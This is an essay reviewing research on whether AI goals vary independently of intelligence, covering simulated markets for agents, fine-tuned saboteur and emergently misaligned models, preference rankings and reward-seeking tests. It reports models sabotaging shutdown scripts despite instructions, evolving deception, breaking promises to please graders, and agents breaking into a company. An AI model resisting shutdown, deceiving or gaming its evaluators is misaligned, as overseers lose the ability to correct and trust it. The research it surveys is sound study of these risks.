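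Everyone in this exchange expects trouble if AI systems start to reproduce freely, but they disagree, mainly about how close that is. Rana and Singh (2026) point out in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators have no reproducible way to tell when a system's ability to evolve requires special controls.

### Would competition favour intelligence itself?

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* instead follows Nick Land in predicting that the winners of a long competition will value greater intelligence for its own sake. The post argues that selection leads agents to value useful means as ends, and that intelligence is the most useful means because it helps in almost every situation, while something like claws helps in only a few. Agents that keep improving their intelligence should therefore outcompete those that don't.

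A paperclip maximiser also has a reason to become more intelligent. According to the post, it would still lose to a rival that simply wanted to be more intelligent, because it would have two burdens the rival would not: keeping track of what a paperclip is as its picture of the world changed, and refusing changes to its own motives that would make it more competitive.

The post infers from human history that intelligence changes the goals it serves. People inherited an urge to explore the next valley and a desire for status, and with enough intelligence these led to rockets, abstract mathematics and maps of the oldest light in the universe. But many people with rockets and mathematics still want food, sex and status, so the new goals have been added to the old ones without replacing them.

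The paperclip maximiser's burdens may also be small. It could put everything into growth while it had rivals and make its paperclips afterwards. Until then, it would behave much like an agent that valued intelligence for its own sake. Suppose the rival's resources grow by 10% a year and the paperclip maximiser's by 9.9%, because preserving its goal takes a little effort. After 100 years, the paperclip maximiser has 91% as much as its rival. After 1,000 years, it has 40%, and after 10,000 years it has about one part in 9,000. The argument therefore needs estimates of the burden and the length of the competition, and the post gives neither.

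The competition might not last long. A machine with a silly goal could get far enough ahead to stop its rivals for good, which the post calls the strongest objection to its view. It replies that a sole ruler would still need intelligence to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't foresee. In the comments, the post's author compared such a ruler to the British Empire, which was once highly inventive but later stagnated and broke up. But a ruler could have the intelligence it needs and still want paperclips. A machine could also copy its goal exactly, while an empire relies on each new generation to accept its goals.

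Another commenter doubted that competition favours great intelligence at all. Ants are very successful because they suit their surroundings. Small, simple AI agents that copied themselves using few resources and took useful tricks from each other might likewise outcompete a few brilliant ones. The author answered that ants aren't competing with us to control the future, and that we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. That is a good reason to expect the most powerful agents to be intelligent, but not to expect most agents to be. A theory based on selection should also be able to explain why ants succeed.

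Other commenters objected that the post attacks a view that defenders of orthogonality don't hold. Neither the possibility reading nor the cost reading is about which agents would win a competition, and one commenter thought it obvious that competition favours some goals over others. In a small poll mentioned in the discussion, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to mean that intelligence and final goals have little or no relationship. If many readers hold something like the frequency reading, the post is a reasonable reply to them, at least for machines that compete for long enough.

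### What a simple market selects for

Until recently, almost everyone argued about selection among AI systems without doing experiments. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up small populations designed to meet Lewontin's conditions. Each population had 20 agents that ran on the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their written instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers.

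Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, mistakes were free, but each token (a word or part of a word) that the agent wrote cost 1 unit. When an agent went bankrupt, the program replaced it with a variant of one of the five most profitable agents, made by having the language model rewrite that agent's instructions "with variation". In a third, neutral condition, the program removed two agents at random each round and copied others at random. There were ten runs of each condition.

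| Condition | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The payments explain why the two markets diverged. An agent that answers correctly with probability *p* gains 100 − 500(1 − *p*) per round in the first market, so it must be right 80% of the time to break even. At 37% accuracy, it loses 215 units per round and goes bankrupt in about five rounds. In the second market, an agent breaks even at 100 tokens, and one that used 309 would also last about five rounds, however accurate it was.

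The model needs to write out its working to get such sums right, so agents that saved tokens also made more mistakes. By the end, instructions in the second market included "You are a silent calculator". In eight of that market's ten runs, every surviving agent descended from a single founder.

This experiment supports part of Hendrycks's argument. Nobody wanted agents that got nine sums out of ten wrong, and none of the agents was trying to cheat, since they didn't know the rules and got no feedback. The selection rules alone produced these careless agents. But the experiment also supports Boudry and Friederich, because the same model and the same way of varying instructions produced careful agents in one market and careless ones in the other. People who choose the rules can get what they want along with unwanted side effects, as may have happened with Belyaev's foxes.

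The second market is also a small counterexample to the idea that competition favours intelligence. Thinking cost more than it earned, so the agents that thought least did best, much as the commenter who mentioned ants would expect. A defender of the idea could fairly reply that a market for sums is much simpler than the rich environments the post refers to.

The experiment has other limits. Selection changed only the instructions, not the underlying language model. Accuracy also rose in the neutral condition. The rise wasn't statistically significant, but it may mean that the rewriting itself favours careful instructions. Pilgrim and colleagues used only one model and chose some of the settings after a trial run.

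The effect of selection may vary between models. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes in which the better-performing half of a group of agents survived each generation and advised the newcomers. Cooperation increased among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but decreased among those based on GPT-4o. The study had no neutral condition, so the changes might not have come from selection.

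Competition can also change agents without removing any of them. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents bid against each other for contracts and rewrote their own instructions as they went. Across 50 scenarios and six language models, they came to misrepresent what they could do, and some eventually denied being dishonest. This is closer to learning than to natural selection, and it shows that competition could make AI systems deceptive even if none ever copied itself.

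None of these results shows selection producing a drive to survive. In Pilgrim's markets, the agents that lasted longest avoided bankruptcy without knowing it was possible. They survived because their answers were accurate or brief. They also couldn't see their balances, and could protect them only by answering arithmetic questions, so caring about staying solvent would have given an agent no advantage. An agent that could check its account, find extra work and argue against its removal might gain a great deal from caring.

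## What do trained AI systems show about abilities and goals?

Researchers can train a language model towards an objective they choose and then repeat the ability tests it took before, whereas nobody has given a crow an entirely new drive. If scores always collapsed after such training, we would have reason to suspect a constraint on which goals can go with which abilities. If they held up, the possibility reading of the thesis would gain support, as long as the training had given the model a goal and not just a habit.

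In most of these experiments, researchers take a finished model and train it further on a small set of examples, which is called fine-tuning. The resulting models are known as "model organisms" because they stand in for dangerous AI systems as laboratory mice stand in for patients.

### Training a model to mislead

In *Open Character Training* (2025), Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues gave three small models 11 characters, including a humorous one, a loving one and a saboteur that hides malice in helpful-sounding advice. For each character, they wrote roughly ten first-person statements. A larger model answered questions in that character, and they trained the small model to prefer those answers to its own. They then had the small model write about itself and talk to a copy of itself, and trained it on the resulting text.

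The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three tests. TruthfulQA has questions that people may get wrong because of common false beliefs, ARC Challenge has school science questions, and MMLU has exam questions from many subjects.

| Model | Version | TruthfulQA | ARC Challenge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 45.9 | 59.2 | 67.4 |
| | Loving | 45.4 | 58.4 | 65.3 |
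| | Saboteur | 34.1 | 41.9 | 53.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Original | 54.7 | 59.0 | 74.1 |
| | Loving | 47.4 | 60.5 | 74.4 |
| | Saboteur | 35.6 | 52.7 | 73.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Original | 43.9 | 59.0 | 60.6 |
| | Loving | 46.6 | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| | Saboteur | 35.8 | 49.3 | 56.8 |

The loving models did about as well as the originals, apart from Qwen's drop on TruthfulQA. The saboteur models did worse, but by very different amounts. On MMLU, the Llama saboteur lost 13.5 points and the Qwen saboteur lost 0.6, which is well within the margin of error. If malice itself reduced ability, we would expect the losses to be more similar.

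The saboteurs' low scores may also result from their character. One of the statements behind that character calls for plausible but misleading information, so a saboteur that gets a science question wrong may be doing what it learned to do. WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, depends less on facts. On that test, the Qwen saboteur scored 67.2% against the original's 59.5%, the Gemma saboteur matched its original, and the Llama saboteur scored about four points lower than its original. As with Tryon's maze-dull rats, a low score can come from a different motive rather than lower ability.

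Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate abilities from goals by measuring how fully a model uses its abilities. Most models estimated a block's height from noisy measurements reasonably well when that was the whole task, but did much worse when it was one step in a larger task. Even an ordinary model's score can therefore understate its ability. To find out what the saboteurs still knew, researchers would have to test them on tasks where right answers helped them do harm.

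When the researchers told the models to drop any role-play and answer as themselves, the retrained models generally kept their new characters better than models that had only been given written instructions to play the part. But a model without any plan can still give subtly bad advice whenever someone asks it a question, so the saboteurs are not clear examples of minds with a malevolent final goal.

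### Does an odd objective cost more?

In one version of the orthogonality thesis, giving an intelligent system an odd goal adds no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. Researchers can roughly test this with model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a particular trait, by measuring how much ability each one loses in training.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 small models that another team had trained to follow hidden rules, such as when to say yes to buying a car. The quality of the models' ordinary conversation had dropped to 85.7% of the original model's. Wang and colleagues then trained fresh copies on the same rules, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers instead of target answers to copy, and these recovered much of the lost quality. Since the rules were the same, the first training method must have caused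 much of the loss.

The team also taught a model to recommend aggressive treatment for young patients, then averaged its weights with the original model's. The bias appeared as often as before when the biased model made up 80% of the average, and fell below the team's threshold only at 60% or less. As the original model's share increased, accuracy on medical questions rose from 82% to 97% of the original's. Much of the loss in accuracy was therefore not needed to produce the bias.

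*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that models can also lose abilities when trained towards values their developers want. Adding harmless examples written by the model itself helped to preserve its abilities. Wang and colleagues advise against adding general chat data, which made their models' reasoning look less natural, but their chat data came from sources other than the models themselves.

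These losses seem to come from narrow training, whether the objective is good, bad or silly, so they give little reason to doubt the cost reading. However, a model can recommend aggressive treatment without planning, so the experiments don't tell us what a model would lose if it were given a strange goal that it had to plan for.

### When narrow training spreads

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported the effects of training GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write computer code with security flaws. According to Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the model then told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for eradicating humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. Others have since produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or even unpopular tastes,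 such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

Training in one small area changed the model's behaviour in many others. This links bad behaviour in one area to bad behaviour in another, but the orthogonality thesis is about how goals relate to intelligence. The spread of bad behaviour would count against the thesis only if it came with a change in ability.

Domingues and colleagues measured both. They trained eight open models on each of 13 data sets known to cause the effect, and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and toxic language. They left out items on the subject of the training. If a model misbehaves in a share *r* of its answers before training and *r*′ afterwards, its shift is

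(*r*′ − *r*)/(1 − *r*).

A model that went from 10% to 55% would have a shift of 0.45/0.9 = 0.5. The table gives each model's average shift, its change in ability (averaged over tests of science, arithmetic and following instructions) and the change in how many of its answers made sense.

| Model | Misbehaviour shift | Ability, percentage points | Sensible answers, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
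| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Llama became much worse behaved while its ability hardly changed, which is roughly what we would expect if conduct and ability can vary independently. Models fine-tuned on the same questions with good answers showed almost no shift in conduct, so fine-tuning alone wasn't the cause. A model's size had no clear relationship with how much its conduct shifted.

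The last column complicates the result. Qwen3-8B did slightly better on the ability tests but gave far fewer sensible answers, so it had lost something those tests didn't measure. Ministral's large shift may also be partly due to its loss of ability. Qwen3.8-27B may have been unaffected because the training method could change only part of its unusual design.

It is also doubtful that these models acquired a new goal. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that the bad behaviour spreads to questions that the original model represents in a similar way to the training examples. They offer this as an alternative to the popular explanation that narrow training brings out an evil character the model learned from text. They recorded the original model's internal activity on 822 questions and measured how far each one lay from the average training example.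 The retrained model's answers tended to be more evil on questions closer to that average. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the average correlation between distance and evil was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The researchers found no such pattern when they simply instructed a model to be evil.

The form of the examples mattered too. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content, the rate of misaligned answers fell by an average of 52.5%. A person who had turned malicious would presumably be malicious in any format. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also reproduced the effect but found it sensitive to superficial features. Earlier work had suggested that a little good training quickly reverses the damage, but they found that this apparent recovery mostly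 disappeared when they controlled for the length of the answers.

A model with a real goal should also keep it from one conversation to the next. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked models 175 clear questions 20 times each and counted the incompatible positions they took on each. A model that split evenly between two positions would score 2. Leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06, while the worst of the fine-tuned models scored roughly 2.5. A model trained on insecure code gave five incompatible identities when asked who it was. Another model, trained on harmless facts that together matched Hitler's biography, often claimed to be Hitler, but it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked, "Who am I?"

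The two least coherent models also lost 16 and 20 points on a test of arithmetic problems, while most of the others lost nothing. That fits Taylor's suspicion that badly inconsistent values don't go with great intelligence, but clumsy training could also have caused both the incoherence and the lower scores. Mixing ordinary examples into the training of models that gave politically slanted answers about economics restored their coherence, which gives some support to the second explanation. Graham and colleagues ran only a few such trials.

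It may still be hard to give a model one isolated bad trait. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to look for training runs that taught the narrow task equally well without causing broad misalignment, and found none. An engineer who wanted a model that wrote insecure code but was otherwise kind would have extra work to do. At least for this way of building a mind, that counts somewhat against the version of the orthogonality thesis that says giving an intelligent agent a goal is no harder than the goal's own complexity makes it. A defender could reply that keeping a trait isolated is part of what makes the goal complicated.

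### Do more capable models want the same things?

The frequency reading says that goals don't vary with intelligence among the minds a process produces. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found evidence against this in 23 language models. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and made each model choose between pairs of them, many times and in both orders. They then looked for a ranking that would explain the choices. In their method, each outcome *x* has an average value μ<sub>x</sub> and a variance σ<sub>x</sub>², and the model chooses *x* over *y* with probability

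Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>)/√(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²)),

where Φ gives the area under a standard bell curve to the left of a point. Suppose the parrot has an average value of 1 and property rights have 0, and both variances are 0.5. The model then picks the parrot 84% of the time. No ranking of this kind fits a model well if its preferences go in circles.

The fit was better in more capable models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes produced circular preferences, where a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their top-ranked option more than 60% of the time. Different models' rankings also became more similar as ability rose.

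More capable models have more similar preferences. This seems to be the evidence the objection from animals needs, since greater intelligence goes with a narrower range of ends. But Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models agree because they learned from overlapping text. Pupils who share a textbook also agree more the better they have learned it, but that doesn't mean every clever person must agree with the textbook. The team also retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the change carried over to new questions, so the model's ability did not fix these preferences.

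Some of the preferences are odd. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Forced choices may exaggerate such preferences, since a model that has none still has to answer A or B. Graham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Khan and others that added a neutral option to comparisons of this kind and found that GPT-4o chose it every time.

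Later work also casts doubt on how coherent the preferences are. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tested whether models become steadily more likely to choose an option as it gradually improves. It found models less coherent than earlier work had claimed, and suggests that reasoning before answering matters more for coherence than model size does. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found that none of six models gave numerical answers consistent with a single set of dollar values. Researchers also disagree about whether larger models answer more or less consistently.

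Even consistent preference rankings may have little influence on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), rankings fitted to seven models predicted new choices with 94.4% accuracy, but the preferences did not work as incentives. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) describes research in which different models stated almost identical values, agreeing much more closely than people do, but often behaved in ways that did not match those values. If a woman always said she loved opera but never went when offered a ticket, we would doubt that opera was one of her final goals.

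An apparent link between intelligence and values can also come from the wording of a question. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) tested the idea that smarter models are more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. After the author removed confusing features from the prompt, four OpenAI models gave the same answer to the trolley dilemma, which asks whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people. GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, then chose to save more lives 99–100% of the time, as the reasoning models did.

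The frequency reading looks doubtful for language models as companies now train them, because their stated values do seem to grow more alike. The evidence that their final goals do the same is much weaker, and the models studied were trained in similar ways.

### Why would a model resist being switched off?

Language models have sometimes avoided being switched off in tests, although no process selected them for survival. In an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, models worked through a series of problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, they learned that the next use of the command would run a script that shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Graham and colleagues, some models often sabotaged the script even though they had been instructed to allow the shutdown.

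The models may have been imitating people. Human writing is full of characters who fight for their lives, and language-model agents have attacked each other in a survival simulation without being told to fight. The models may instead have reasoned instrumentally, like Russell's coffee robot, that they couldn't finish their problems once they were shut off. Or the instructions may have been ambiguous, since they asked the models both to solve the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent this.

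Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda tested the last explanation in 2025. When they stated clearly in the prompt that accepting shutdown took priority over completing the task, the resistance largely disappeared. That result is hard to explain as pure imitation, because characters who fight for their lives rarely give up when an order is made clearer. It also counts against the idea that the models' only aim was to finish the problems, because a model with only that aim would have resisted a clear order too.

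But instrumental reasoning could still have contributed to the resistance. A model that interprets its instructions as putting the problems first has to work out that the script would keep it from finishing them, and then find a way around it. In that case, the ambiguity gave the model its goal, and instrumental reasoning led it to resist. Engineers can remove this resistance with a clearer prompt only if they foresee the conflict. If they don't, a system that controls its own power supply could be hard to stop.

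*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) distinguishes the claim that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations from the stronger claim that future systems will probably resist when doing so would cause an existential catastrophe. It treats the first claim as supported, but notes that most of the results for the other twelve models in Schlatter's study might count as evidence against widespread resistance. If intelligence brought a drive to survive, we would expect resistance to be more general and harder to remove with a single sentence. Neither finding counts against the possibility reading of the orthogonality thesis.

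Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models expressed more opposition to changes in their values, as Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence would predict. They add that this doesn't mean current models actively resist such changes. More capable models also tended to dislike coercive power more, which fits less well with a general desire for control.

### Do models learn human values from text?

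Heylighen predicts that language models take on human values from human writing. The growing agreement between models gives this prediction some support. So does Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger models follow the human pattern more closely than smaller ones when choosing between money now and money later. People tend to discount a reward heavily for the first delay and less for each further one. The model that learned harmless facts about Hitler's life could begin to speak as Hitler only because it had learned from text which facts and opinions belonged to him.

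The same example shows a weakness in the prediction. Human writing contains the values of saints, swindlers and dictators, so almost any human-like behaviour would fit the prediction. GPT-4o was trained on human text, yet it produced arguments for eradicating humanity after some further training on insecure code. If GPT-4o got its values from the text, it also got from the text the alternative values that a little further training could bring out.

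Shared text may not be the main reason that models agree. When Maiya and colleagues trained their three models to be loving, the average correlation between the models' rankings of about 150 character traits rose from 0.44 to 0.87. Developers train most chatbots to be helpful and harmless, and this similar training could produce much of the agreement that Mazeika and colleagues attribute to shared text. Comparing models before and after this training would help to separate its influence from that of the text.

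Heylighen also denies that language models have a drive to survive or dominate, which is hard to reconcile with his first claim. Most of the people who wrote the training text wanted to live, so a model that absorbed their values should have absorbed that wish too. In forced choices, GPT-4o ranked its own wellbeing above some people's, which hints that it might have absorbed the wish to live, but such choices are weak evidence of a drive.

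### What behaviour can't reveal

Suppose an automatic grader rewards a model for honest answers. A model that aims to be honest and one that aims to please the grader will give the same answers, so nobody can tell them apart by watching. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewarded completing the task and that OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, while the other implied the reverse. They then gave both copies a task that could be completed only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

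One experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run for ability, with no safety training. The early version broke a promise it had made 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 24% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A late version did so 87% of the time in the first case and 9% in the second. In a separate test, training another OpenAI model to cheat on tasks raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

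More training of this kind therefore made the model's behaviour depend more on what it believed the grader wanted, at least in some tasks. If the training also made the model more able, this result is further evidence against the frequency reading for that method. The aim is unlike any drive that natural selection favoured, though schoolchildren also learn to write what examiners want to read. A concern with scoring may also matter outside such experiments. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their evaluation scored them.

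Even this method doesn't identify a final goal. Højmark and colleagues count a model as seeking reward whether it wants the grader's approval for its own sake or to avoid modification and protect some other aim. The two kinds of model should behave differently once no grader can affect them, because a model with some other aim would no longer have a reason to seek approval. To test this, researchers would have to convince the model that nobody was grading it, but some of the models that Højmark and colleagues studied already recognised such set-ups as tests.
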